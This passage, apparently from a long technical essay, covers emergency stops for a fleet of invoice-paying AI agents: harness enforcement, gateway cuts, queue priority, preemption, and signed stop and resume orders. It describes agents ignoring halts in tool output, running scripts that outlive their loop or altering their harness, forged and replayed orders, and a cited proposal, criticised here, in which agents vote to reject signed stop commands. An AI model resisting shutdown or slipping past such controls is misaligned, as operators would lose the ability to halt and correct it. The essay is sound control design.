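Developers could train models to obey stop commands more reliably, which would be useful because a cooperating model can stop at a safe point and report what it left undone. The model's conversation may show, for example, that an invoice has a ledger entry but no payment yet, whereas the harness handles a series of tool calls and the gateway a series of requests. Unless someone has written rules for every kind of half-finished job, the model is therefore the component best able to choose where to stop.

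A halt message that relies on the agent's obedience can also work on agents whose harness the company does not control. Suppose a supplier's agent logs in to the company's invoice portal and starts submitting duplicates. The company can close the connection, but an agent that gets an unexplained error may try again. A halt message that gives a reason lets a cooperative agent stop and tell its own operator. The Recuse Signal is most useful in cases like this, where the agent would otherwise get no explanation.

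This kind of training conflicts with security, however. To resist instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email, a model should distrust orders in tool output, but a server's genuine halt arrives there too. The OpenAI models ignored the halt in tool output, which is bad for cooperation but is what a security engineer would want if an attacker had sent the halt. In the test at the door, Claude Code instead treated the server's banner as more authoritative than the claim of permission in its prompt. A false claim of permission is therefore less likely to make it ignore a genuine refusal, but an attacker can more easily stop it with a forged one. As developers train models to ignore planted instructions, halts in tool output will probably work less often, unless the models can verify who sent them.

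Where the company runs the loop, enforcement should take priority because it can be tested like any other software and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The company can still get most of the benefit of a graceful finish. When a stop arrives, the harness could block every tool except those that complete or roll back the current invoice, tell the model why, and give it 8 seconds (an illustrative figure) before ending the loop, whatever the model has done. At one write every 2 seconds, an agent that ignores the order could make about four more writes, and only with the tools for closing an invoice.

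The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also favours enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that on 20 August 2026 the agency published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents, and that it is working on formal guidance to replace it. The agency tells organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It notes that important constraints can be lost during long tasks when the harness compresses the context, which Yue believed had happened to hers, and suggests repeating critical instructions.

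The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, but warns that ending the AI process may not be enough. Turner reports that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, and recommends running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separately where possible.

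### Cuts beyond the harness

This caution is justified because an agent that can run commands can start a script that keeps running after the loop has ended. With enough access, the agent could also alter the harness. Neither the script nor an altered harness can bypass a gateway on another machine, provided the agent's traffic has no other way out. The NCSC therefore recommends denying network access by default and allowing only the connections a task requires. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had said after earlier incidents in AI evaluations that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own.

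A gateway that blocks an agent refuses its next request, but it must also close the agent's open connections, or a long transfer will continue. It can't recall a payment that the payment service has accepted. Each agent should have its own identity, as the NCSC advises, because if all 200 share one, blocking one agent blocks all of them.

Cutting the agent's connection to the model stops it from making new decisions, but any script it has already started can keep running. This suits an agent that is behaving strangely in ways nobody understands, because it can't plan any further. If a script is already sending payments, the operator needs to block the route to the payment service.

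Revoking access through the credential service can be slower than it appears. Some services check every request with the credential service, so a revocation takes effect at once. Others accept any credential that has a valid signature and has not expired, so a revoked credential with 15 minutes left may keep working until it expires. The NCSC recommends short lifetimes for reasons like this, and also suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The company can then revoke access by setting the proxy to stop adding the credential, and the agent's next request fails.

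Switching off the machine stops any software on it, including a harness that an agent has tampered with. It also does the most damage to unfinished work, because nothing can complete or roll back. The stop may not last, because many companies run a supervisor program that restarts crashed processes within seconds and, unless configured otherwise, will do the same after an emergency stop.

The company should therefore send a stop command to the harness, which can act before the next write and tracks unfinished tool calls. If the command has not taken effect within the 10 seconds allowed, the gateway should block that agent automatically. An operator should cut power only when the harness and the gateway have both failed, or when nobody can tell which of the company's controls the agent has altered.

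### Separate paths that fail together

A backup path is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons. Let *s* be the probability that something both paths rely on is down, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each path fails for independent reasons of its own. The probability that neither works is

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*₁*p*₂.

Suppose each path is down 1% of the time. If they share nothing, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or 1 hour in 10,000. If half of each path's failures come from a shared sign-in service, so that the shared failure rate *s* and the separate rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are each 0.5%, both are down about 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often. Better equipment on either path alone would barely reduce that figure.

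Facebook had a separate path and lost it together with the main one. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. A bug in an audit tool let the command through, and it disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, were still running, but they withdrew from the internet, as they were configured to do if they lost contact with the data centres. Without name lookups, many of the internal tools that engineers used to repair outages stopped working.

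Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, wrote the next day that the out-of-band network was down as well. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security also slowed them. The services were unavailable for about six hours.

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter, and the core routers crashed after receiving more routing information than they could handle. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. Xona Partners, consultants who reviewed the outage for the Canadian regulator, found that the network for managing the routers ran over the same core as customers' traffic. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phone and internet service, so those handling the incident struggled to reach one another. The company had to send staff SIM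 cards from other carriers and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Emergency calls failed because many phones stayed connected to Rogers's radio masts instead of switching to another carrier that could have put the call through. The masts were still transmitting although the core behind them had failed. An operator's console can mislead in the same way if it shows a healthy connection to a broker that is delivering nothing. If confirmation of a stop doesn't arrive, the company should switch to the backup path, whatever the console shows.

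### A dependency check for the company

Facebook and Rogers needed the lost path to restore service. For a stop, a shared failure is dangerous only if the agents can keep working through it. A power loss in the machine room disables the stop, but it also halts the agents. The company should look for components whose failure would disable the stop while leaving the agents able to write.

Suppose that in the company's first design, the operators' console sends stop commands through the message broker to the harness. As a backup, operators can sign in to the gateway's administration page and block an agent. As a last resort, someone can enter the machine room and switch off the servers. To check the design, the company removes one component at a time on paper and works out which of these methods would still work. The company and the results here are invented.

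| Component that fails | Can the agents still write? | Stop through the harness | Block at the gateway | Switch-off in the machine room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message broker | Yes, for invoices they have already fetched | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name servers | Yes, to addresses they have stored | No | No | Yes |
| Operators' internet connection | Yes | No | No | Yes, after a journey |
| Sign-in service | Yes, until their credentials expire | No | No | No, because the door badges depend on it |
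| Model provider | Only through scripts already running | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to the machine room | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

A sign-in service failure is the worst case because it closes all three paths while the agents continue to pay invoices. The remedy is inexpensive. The gateway gets a local account that doesn't use the sign-in service, the operators keep the gateway's numerical address on a card, and someone on call holds a metal key to the machine room. A mobile data connection from a different carrier covers the loss of the operators' usual line. The local account should only be able to block agents, so that a thief who obtained it could halt the company's work but not release a stopped agent.

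The company should also ask which of these components an agent can alter. Deng and colleagues' agent cut off its own machine, and an agent with similar permissions could unintentionally shut the operators out. No agent should be able to change the gateway, name servers, sign-in service or firewall rules between an operator and the harness. That includes any agent that maintains the company's network, even if a person then has to make those changes by hand.

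A check on paper finds only the dependencies that someone remembers. The console and the gateway may run on the same cloud provider, or rely on security certificates that expire at the same time. To find dependencies like these, the company has to disconnect the components one at a time, at a quiet hour, and try to stop an agent after each one.

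## Reserving capacity for emergency messages

In the company's design, a stop normally travels through the same message broker as the invoices. A fully separate path would avoid the broker, but stops and invoices would still share other resources, such as the harness's processor or the account with the model provider. The company can protect urgent messages on shared resources in four ways. A separate queue keeps them from waiting behind routine messages, and strict priority means the broker empties that queue before serving any other. Reserved headroom is capacity that routine work may not use, even when that capacity is idle. Preemption interrupts work already under way.

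A separate queue helps little if the broker serves its queues in turn. Lecture notes from the University of Connecticut (2018) describe "limited service", in which a server handles up to a fixed number of messages from one queue before moving to the next. If the limit is 500 messages and each takes 10 ms (both figures are illustrative), a stop message at the head of its own queue can wait 5 seconds for its turn, which is half the time the company allows for a stop to arrive and take effect.

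### The wait with and without priority

Suppose the broker can handle 100 messages a second, one at a time. Messages arrive at random, and handling times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 ms. These figures, like all the company's figures below, are illustrative.

In a single queue, a new message waits for the broker to finish the message in service and then everything ahead of it in the queue. Let *R* be the mean remaining work of the message in service, counted as zero when the broker is idle, and let *ρ* be the load, the fraction of the time the broker is busy. If the mean wait is *W*, the messages ahead in the queue amount to *ρW* of work on average. So *W* = *R* + *ρW*, which gives

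*W* = *R*/(1 − *ρ*).

Under strict priority, an urgent message waits only for the message in service and for other urgent messages ahead of it. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the mean wait for the top class by the same steps:

*W*₁ = *R*/(1 − *ρ*₁),

where *ρ*₁ is the load from the top class alone.

At 95 messages a second, the load is 0.95, so the broker is busy 95% of the time. With exponential handling times, a message in service has another 10 ms to go on average, however long the broker has been working on it, so *R* is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 ms. The mean wait in a single queue is 9.5/0.05 = 190 ms. If stops and alarms have priority and add almost nothing to the load, their mean wait is about 9.5 ms.

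The difference of 180 ms hardly matters in an emergency that lasts 100 seconds, but priority matters at month end, when 150 messages a second arrive for ten minutes. The load then exceeds 1, so the single-queue formula no longer applies and the backlog grows by 50 messages a second. After ten minutes, 30,000 messages are waiting, and a new message in a single queue waits 300 seconds. With priority, a stop message still waits only about 10 ms, the mean remaining work when the broker is always busy. If arrivals then fall back to 95 a second, the backlog shrinks by only 5 messages a second and takes another 100 minutes to clear.

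Priority delays routine messages very little as long as urgent messages are rare. Virtamo's formula for the wait of routine messages, the second class, is *R*/((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)). If urgent messages take up a thousandth of the broker's capacity and the total load stays at 0.95, a routine message waits about 0.2 ms longer than it would in a single queue.

However, strict priority can't shorten *R*, because the broker still finishes the message it has started. One 2-second message every 100 seconds, perhaps an invoice with a large scan attached, adds only 2% to the load but raises *R* from 9.5 to 29.5 ms. The company should keep large files off the broker or split them into pieces.

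Most of the benefit also disappears if routine senders mark their messages urgent. Suppose they do so until *ρ*₁ reaches 0.9, with the total load still at 0.95. A stop's mean wait rises tenfold to 95 ms, half of what it would be without priority. A correctly marked routine message waits 1.9 seconds, which gives its sender a reason to mark the next one urgent. At month end, if the same proportion of senders use the mark, 142 urgent messages a second reach a broker that can handle 100, and after ten minutes a stop waits about 250 seconds. The company therefore needs rules against mislabelling, and it should put stops in a separate class with higher priority than anything an agent can send.

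### Priority on the telephone

Telephone networks have long given some calls priority during congestion. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs, gives priority to landline calls from officials and emergency workers. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the caller dials an access number and enters a PIN, and the call can then queue for up to 30 seconds until a line is free. GETS is designed to complete 90% of calls when the volume is eight times the network's normal capacity, and CISA says that it has consistently met this target in real emergencies. The same target would be too low for stop orders, because one in ten would fail, and an order that queued for 30 seconds would exceed the company's 10-second limit.

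GETS has a counterpart for mobile phones. CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* reports a 95% success rate for it and states that its calls do not preempt calls in progress. In 2022, the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, expressly permitted carriers to cut off or degrade other calls, except those to 911, for priority users at any level, but did not require them to do so.

A phone on a congested network has to register and request priority before it can receive it, so in the same order the FCC authorised priority for those signals too. For the same reason, the company should extend priority to the operator's login and the page with the stop button. The FCC also dropped a rule that made users invoke priority separately for each call, after hearing that the rule hindered emergency response. Similarly, an operator under pressure shouldn't have to remember to mark a stop command as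 urgent.

*Communications Resource Priority for the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Schulzrinne and Polk, 2006) defines a standard header, Resource-Priority, for labelling urgent internet calls. Its values, such as `dsn.flash`, consist of a priority scheme ("dsn") and a level within it ("flash"). The schemes for two US defence networks preempt lower-priority calls, while those for GETS and WPS put the new call in a queue. In either case, the server first checks that the sender is authorised to use the label.

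By default, a server that does not recognise the label treats the call as ordinary. This lets calls go through when they cross networks with different schemes, but a call can lose its priority without anyone noticing. The company should choose the same fallback, because a slow stop is better than none, and have the broker report which class it applied. An operator can then use the gateway immediately if a stop went out as routine traffic.

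Under the standard, a caller in a queue can also receive a notice, so that he doesn't mistake the delay for a failure, and a phone that loses its call to preemption receives the reason. The company's harness should likewise record why it ended a tool call. Otherwise a program that receives only an error may retry the payment.

### Why a car needs no preemption

In many vehicles, the brakes, engine and windows exchange messages over one shared pair of wires, the CAN bus. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) gives every message an identifier that also sets its priority, with lower numbers going first. When two units start to send at the same moment, each transmits its identifier bit by bit and compares what it sends with what appears on the bus. A 0 overwrites a 1. Suppose a brake message begins 0001 and a window message 0011. The first two bits match, but on the third the window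 unit sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops sending. The brake unit continues without delay.

Engineers assign these priorities when they design the system, according to CAN in Automation's *Classical Controller Area Network (CAN)*. The identifier also describes what the message contains, so a unit can't raise the priority of a window message without changing what the message is declared to contain. The company could copy this by giving each signal in its specification a fixed class.

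CAN has strict priority but no preemption, since a unit can start sending only when the bus is idle. It doesn't need preemption because every message is short. A standard message carries at most 8 bytes of data and occupies a bus running at 1 megabit per second for little more than a tenth of a millisecond. Barring errors, the most urgent message waits no longer than that for the one in progress, whereas an agent's steps have no such time limit.

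### An agent that reads messages only between steps

Suppose an agent checks for new messages only when it finishes a step. Nine steps in ten take 10 seconds, and one in ten takes 600 seconds, perhaps because it runs a script that pays a batch of invoices. The average step lasts 69 seconds, so one might expect a stop message to wait about half that.

The true figure is much higher, because a random moment is far more likely to fall in a long step. Ten typical steps last 690 seconds, of which the long one takes 600. A stop therefore arrives during a long step 87% of the time and then waits 300 seconds on average. The other 13% of the time it arrives during a short step and waits 5 seconds. The mean wait is

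(600 × 300 + 90 × 5)/690 ≈ 261.5 seconds.

If *S* is the length of a step, the mean wait is E[*S*²]/(2E[*S*]), which here is 36,090/138. Because the lengths are squared, a few very long steps account for almost all of the mean wait.

This arrangement matches a queueing theory model in the University of Connecticut notes, in which a server takes "vacations" and new arrivals have to wait for its return. Each of the agent's steps corresponds to a vacation, because a stop message that arrives during a step has to wait until the step ends.

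Priority in the broker would save about 0.2 seconds of these 261. Only about one stop in seven would reach the agent within the company's 10-second limit, those that arrive during a short step or in the last 10 seconds of a long one. At one write every 2 seconds, the script would make about 130 more payments during an average wait. Checking for a stop before each tool call, as the company's harness does, doesn't help if a single call lasts ten minutes. The harness has to be able to preempt a running tool, which means that one part of it must listen for stops during a tool call and be able to end the call.

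Preemption can destroy work. Lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology explain that a person may switch jobs fairly easily, while an interrupted machine may need setting up again or may ruin the product. The company's tools differ in the same way. The harness can abandon a model request or a database search with little loss, but it can't safely abandon a payment script in the middle of a transfer. The script should therefore check for a stop after every payment. This reduces the longest wait from 600 seconds to about 2 and ensures that the script never leaves a payment half made.

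Some tools belong to other firms and cannot be interrupted. The company can instead limit how much work each call to them contains, much as CAN limits the length of a message. If no step lasted longer than 10 seconds, the mean wait would be at most 5 seconds. The longest wait would still use up the entire allowance, so a limit of 3 or 4 seconds would be safer.

### Agents that interrupt each other

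Researchers have begun to let agents interrupt one another's messages, although their aim is to save computation. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one agent sends its message in chunks, which are 16 tokens (word fragments) long by default. After each chunk, the receiving agent decides whether it has heard enough. If it interrupts, the sender stops and waits for the reply.

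Models guided only by a prompt interrupted too early. When scheduling meetings, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had almost four chunks. They missed information they needed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. The researchers then trained a model, HandRaiser, on interruptions that had saved tokens without harming the result. It reduced generated tokens by 32.2% on average, with comparable or better performance.

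Receiving the model's response in chunks is useful for an emergency stop because the harness can check for a stop after each chunk and discard the rest, without any model having to judge whether the interruption is wise. The early interruptions are a reason not to let agents preempt each other freely. An agent that has read half of a supplier list may wrongly feel sure that the list is corrupt and halt 199 other agents. The experiments used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, on a guessing game, meeting schedules and debates, so the exact rates may not carry over to invoice work. Until the company has measured its own agents, it would be safer to let them only raise an alarm or request a throttle.

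### Priority inversion

A stop command can reach the harness in 10 ms and still have no effect for minutes, because the code that carries it out is waiting for a resource that routine work is holding. Engineers call this priority inversion.

Suppose the stop handler has to mark agent 41's record in a database to stop the agent. The agent's current job has locked that record while it waits for an answer from the model, and its request is queued behind those of the other 199 agents. The stop message passed all the routine traffic in the broker, but now it has to wait for the same agents' traffic at the model provider. If that queue takes four minutes to clear, the stop also takes four minutes.

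Operating systems often solve this with priority inheritance, which lends the urgent task's priority to the task holding the lock. Agent 41's request would move to the front, finish and release the record. This works well when one scheduler controls everything, but the company can't reorder requests within an external provider's service. It is more reliable to build a stop handler that doesn't depend on any resource that routine work can hold.

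| Shared resource | How routine work delays the stop | What the company changes or reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Database record | A job holds the lock | The handler writes stops to a table that no agent can lock |
| Database connections | The agents occupy all 50 | Two more connections that only the handler may use |
| Threads in the harness | All of them are waiting for tools | One thread that only listens for stops |
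| Model quota | The agents use up the requests allowed per minute | The stop itself needs no model, and 5% of the quota is set aside for closing unfinished work |
| Broker memory | 30,000 waiting invoices fill it, and it refuses new messages | Space for 1,000 emergency messages |

Routine work must not use these reserves, even when they have gone unused for months. An agent that took one of the two spare connections for a ten-minute job could still be holding it when the stop message arrived. Spare capacity also helps a system recover from errors. Bosch warns against loading a CAN bus to 100%, because a unit with a history of faults may need the bus to be idle briefly before it can finish reporting an error.

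If the broker's memory does fill up, the company has to decide which messages to drop. Schulzrinne and Polk let a server drop waiting requests of lower priority once its queues reach an overall limit. The company can drop invoice messages in the same way only if the senders keep copies and resend them.

A security check can cause the same kind of delay. According to CISA, GETS calls go through automatically if the system that checks PINs fails. The company could reasonably do the same for orders to stop, where refusing a genuine order is worse than obeying a fake one, but not for orders to resume.

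### Limits for each sender

Emergency messages can also congest their own class. If the supplier list is corrupt and all 200 agents raise an alarm every second, the broker receives twice as many alarms as it can handle. Stops still get through if they have their own class with higher priority than alarms, but a new alarm about a different problem could wait for minutes.

The broker should limit alarms separately for each sender and merge repeats instead of discarding them. If it accepted only the first 100 alarms a minute from all senders combined, one malfunctioning agent could use up the allowance, and another agent's only warning about leaked customer records would be lost.

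For example, each agent's harness could send the first alarm of each kind immediately, hold back and count any repeats for the next 60 seconds, and then send one message with the count and a list of the records affected. In the supplier example, the broker would handle the 200 first alarms in about 2 seconds. After that it would receive 200 summaries a minute, which would take about 3% of its capacity, while the unmerged alarms would have needed 200%. The harness has to merge the alarms before they enter the broker, or the repeats will already have taken up the capacity the limit was meant to protect.

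How well merging works depends heavily on which alarms the harness treats as the same kind. If it compares the full text, it will not merge "order 1041 missing" with "order 1042 missing". If it treats all alarms from one agent as the same, an alarm about a missing order number can hide one about a data leak for a minute. A short, fixed list of alarm codes avoids both problems, provided that a repeat with a higher severity counts as a new alarm.

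Merging stop orders needs more care. The broker can merge two identical stops for one agent only if nobody sent a resume between them. Otherwise it would discard the later stop as a duplicate and leave the agent running. Priority can cause a similar error by changing the order of messages. If an operator resumes an agent and then stops it again, the stop may overtake the resume, which then restarts the agent. The company should number these orders as it issues them, and the harness should ignore any resume with a lower number than the latest stop.

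## Authenticating stops, resumes and overrides

Numbering the orders protects the company only if outsiders can't forge a numbered order. Before the harness acts, it has to establish who sent the order, that the sender has the authority to give it, which agent and action it applies to, that nobody has altered it, and that it is new.

A digital signature solves part of the authentication problem. The sender's device uses a private key to compute the signature from the exact bytes of the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A shared password would be weaker, because every agent's harness would need a copy to check orders, and an intruder who extracted it from one harness could command all 200 agents.

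The signature has to be on the message itself, because an encrypted connection does not identify the original sender when an intermediary relays the message. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) notes that proxies and gateways often end one encrypted connection and open another. The company's broker does the same, so from the connection alone the harness can tell only that an order came from the broker.

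### The fields of a signed resume

Several people have proposed formats for such messages in Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit these working documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and they expire within six months unless someone updates them. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) defines a token that an agent signs for each tool call. The company needs something similar for messages from a person to a harness. A resume message for agent 41 might contain these fields, shown with invented values.

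| Field | Example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Operator 2 | Hide which key and which authority the harness should check |
| Target | Agent 41 | Use a resume for a harmless test agent to release agent 41 |
| Action | Resume | Relabel a signed stop as a resume |
| Digest | A fingerprint of the attached list of permissions | Keep the order and swap the list |
| Sequence number | 118 | Use an old copy again |
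| Expiry | 14:22, two minutes after signing | Hold the order back and deliver it hours later |
| Signature | Computed over all the other fields | Write the whole message himself |

The digest comes from a hash function, which turns any amount of text into a short value of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. The operator signs the digest, and the harness recomputes it from the list it has received. Both have to write the data in exactly the same form, since one extra space changes the digest. Cao and Arango Gutierrez therefore fix the order of the fields and forbid unnecessary spaces.

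A valid signature shows that someone used operator 2's key, but not that operator 2 may give this order. To check that, the harness needs a table of permissions that no agent can edit. In the company's plan, any operator who has seen the cause may release one agent, but only the head of operations may release all 200. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) ties authority to position in a hierarchy instead. An issuer at `/org/acme_finance` can stop anything below that path and nothing outside it. This is simple to check, but the company would still need its table, because two operators at the same level may have different powers.

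### A replayed resume

Last Tuesday, operator 2 ended an incident by resuming agent 41 with order 118, and an intruder who could read the broker's traffic kept a copy of the order. At 09:05 this morning, agent 41 is paying the wrong supplier, and operator 1 stops it with order 131. At 09:06, the intruder sends the copy. Its signature is genuine, operator 2 is authorized to resume this agent, and the target, action and digest are all correct. The harness rejects the order because its number is lower than 131, the highest it has accepted for agent 41.

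The expiry time would have caught this copy too, but the company needs both checks. If an operator had stopped the agent again one minute after releasing it, the copy would have been valid for another minute, and the agent could have rejected it only by its number. An intruder who can block messages could also intercept a new resume, wait until the operators had decided to leave the agent stopped, and deliver it that evening. Its number would be the highest so far, so the agent could reject it only by its expiry time.

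Cao and Arango Gutierrez use a random number instead of a sequential one. The proxy that checks their tokens stores each number for at least 600 seconds and rejects any token that is more than 300 seconds old or whose number is already stored, so it rejects copies. This works as long as the proxy has room for enough numbers. At the company's illustrative rate of 100 writes a second, it would need to store 60,000. They also specify a store of limited size that drops old entries. One with room for 10,000 would drop each number after 100 seconds, and the proxy would then accept a copy for the next 200 seconds.

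Stops and resumes are rare enough to be numbered in sequence, which requires the harness to keep only one number per agent. It must store that number on disk, or it will treat recently received orders as new after a restart.

Howlett's example commands contain neither a random number nor a sequence number. One of them ends an agent's session and has no expiry time. Unless the receiver keeps its own record, anyone who captured that command could resend it after the operator had restarted the agent. The examples also give the time only to the minute, so a receiver couldn't tell which of two commands from the same minute came later.

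The company can add a stronger check for resumes. Whenever the harness stops an agent, it generates a random identifier for that stop and reports it to the operators, who must include it in the resume. A resume from last week can't restart an agent that was stopped this morning, because it doesn't contain the new identifier. The check works even when the clocks disagree or the operators' numbering service is down.

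### Why the model can't do the checking

The model receives every order as text, so anyone who can write to the agent can write "signature valid, operator 2". Checking a real signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers. The model could call a tool to do this, but it would first have to decide to, and the result would also come back as text. The harness should therefore verify the order on its separate connection and change what the agent can do before notifying the model.

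The same reasoning applies to any field in which a sender describes itself. In *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), each request for permission states its source, such as a scheduler, a user interface or a language model. The component that decides on the request must not let this value change its verdict, because a caller could otherwise raise its own privileges by naming a different source.

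The operators' private keys must also be out of the agents' reach. Kasselman and colleagues require that a language model have no access to an agent's credentials, since planted instructions could lead it to use or reveal them. An agent that can operate the laptop an operator uses to sign orders could sign its own resume order.

People will still type "stop" or "be more careful" into a conversation, and developers have given their models rules for requests the models can't verify. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviours more than requests to be more careful, which applies the company's distinction between stops and resumes to conversation. It also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

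The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on where the text appears. Instructions in tool output, such as a halt in a server's reply, have no authority by default, even if they ask for caution, and the model should treat them as information. A "stop" typed by a clerk would count as a user's instruction. Both companies revise these documents, so an operator should read the version that applies to the model in use. Neither document makes a line of text proof of who sent it, and a model may fail to follow its developer's rules.

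### Forged stops and the Polish trains

Designers disagree about whether a stop should need a signature. Some would accept any stop, because refusing a genuine one lets the harm continue. Others fear that saboteurs will use an open channel to halt the work.

Poland's railways had an open channel of this kind in August 2023, when the radio-stop signal that halts trains did not authenticate its sender. Gizmodo's *Poland's Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* reports that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Wired anyone with $30 of equipment could send the command on the right frequency. The necessary knowledge was public, as with the blue boxes. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* repeats Wired's report that a short YouTube video was enough to learn the method.

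On the night of 25 August, someone sent the signal near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and stopped or delayed about 20 trains, Kyiv Post reported. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, said passengers had been in no danger, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). In some of that weekend's incidents, people also broadcast the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, which relies on the Polish magazine Wprost, says the first trains stopped at about 23:30 and traffic resumed at about 02:00. More false signals stopped trains between Warsaw and Białystok on 27 August.

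Police arrested two Polish men in their twenties, one of them a police officer. When ASIS International published its article, the authorities had not said whether they suspected sabotage or a prank. Unauthorised radio-stop signals had been a problem before that weekend. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined disruption from such signals over the years 2020 to 2023.

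People on either side of the debate over authenticating stop signals can cite this case. Nobody seems to have been hurt and the trains near Szczecin were running again within hours, whereas a train that ignored a genuine signal might have hit something. But the attack cost next to nothing, and within two days people had repeated it elsewhere in the country.

For a harness, the price of a signature check isn't delay, since a computer can verify a signature in about a millisecond. The price is the genuine stops that the check rejects because a key has expired, a clock is wrong or an operator has left his security token at home. Suppose the company typically has to stop ten agents at once, so that both costs are ten times those used earlier for one agent. A forged stop then costs $5,000, and refusing a genuine one costs $500,000. There are four genuine stops a year, and the check wrongly rejects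 2% of them. (All these figures are illustrative.) The expected cost of checking is

4 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $40,000 a year.

Each forged stop costs the company $5,000, so the break-even point for checking signatures is eight forged stops a year. If the company would accept six without the check, they would cost $30,000 and it should leave the check out, but if it would accept nine, they would cost $45,000 and it should include the check. The break-even point falls to four if better handling of keys halves the rate of wrong rejections.

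The calculation assumes that the signature check catches every forgery and, less plausibly, that forgeries arrive at a steady rate. A company may see none for years and then nine in a week, once somebody discovers that they work. It can't estimate how many forgeries to expect from years without any, which is a reason to build the check before it seems worthwhile.

The company can also choose a response between full obedience and refusal. When an unsigned stop arrives from inside the company's network, the harness can pause the agents at once and call an operator, who either signs a stop or releases them. This way, the harness doesn't refuse any genuine stops. If two idle hours cost $5,000 and the operator answers within ten minutes, a forged stop costs at most about $420, and nine a year cost at most $3,750.

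A forger could send a new unsigned stop every ten minutes, so after, say, three unsigned stops in an hour, the harness should accept only signed ones. Unsigned orders also must not change the stored sequence number. Otherwise, a forger could number a stop 999,999, and the harness would treat every genuine resume after it as an old copy.

### Agents that vote on a signed stop

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) extends the concern about false stops to orders with a valid signature. Agents in the two highest-risk tiers vote if their own policy marks a signed command as anomalous, such as an order to shut down a hospital. If more than about 75% vote to reject the command, the fleet ignores it and alerts a board of human reviewers. The agents also enter a restricted mode that allows only pre-approved safe operations and contact with the authority.

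Aylward wants the fleet to survive an attacker who has taken over the authority that issues the orders. The restricted mode makes the proposal less reckless than it sounds, since the agents don't simply carry on. But the vote gives them a veto over their own stop just when people have reason to doubt their judgement. If 200 agents run the same model and have read the same corrupted supplier list, they will probably vote the same way. Aylward has them sign their votes, which shows who voted but not whether they judged well. He also lists a legally compelled authority among the threats the vote guards against, so the agents could reject a lawful order.

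The company should not involve the agents in authenticating these orders. If it worries about a stolen key, it can limit what each key can stop and require more people to approve the most damaging orders.

### Stronger proof for restoring a power

The harness can respond to a doubtful stop order with a cautious half-measure, but its only cautious response to a doubtful resume order is to leave the agent stopped. Likewise, if an override to lift a restriction is doubtful, the cautious response is to keep the restriction. By the earlier calculation, the harness should carry out either kind of order only if it is about 99% likely to be genuine, so a signature from an unlocked phone isn't enough.

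In Aylward's design, an agent can't restart without a token from the authority, which may add conditions such as installing a patch first. In Howlett's, only the authority that suspended an agent, or a higher one, can release it. But after his "Terminate" command, the agent's operator may restart it. That command would not count as a stop under the company's specification, which allows only a resume to restart an agent.

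Howlett also gives an example of a suspension that expires after an hour and three-quarters, but doesn't explain what happens then. The expiry time is harmless if it is only the deadline for a receiver to accept the command, but if it ends the suspension, the agent starts again without an order from anyone. The company should write down that an expiry time limits only when the harness may accept an order, and that a stop lasts until someone lifts it.

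For overrides, Saha's rules on approvals are more detailed. An approval has a deadline and works once. The system evaluates the action again when the agent uses the approval, so a stop ordered in the meantime still prevents the action. Under these rules, the company's override to delete customer records would list the exact records, expire within minutes and fail if agent 41 had since been stopped. *CHEQ*, by Rosenberg, White and Jennings, similarly has a person use a signed object to confirm an agent's proposed action before it happens.

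A signed confirmation is reliable only if the operator saw an accurate description of what he was signing. He can't read a digest, and an intruder who controls the console could show him "merge 2 records" while he signs the deletion of 2,000. The device that holds the key should therefore display the action, the number of records and the agent's name on its own screen.

Stops and resumes should also have different credentials. Saha requires at least two roles, so that the credential an agent uses to request permission can't also grant it. But the administrator role covers the kill switch, approvals and policy reloading. With just these two roles, an on-call operator who only needs to stop agents would carry a credential that can also loosen the rules for all of them. Saha allows more roles, and the company should add one that can only stop agents.

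### Lost and stolen keys

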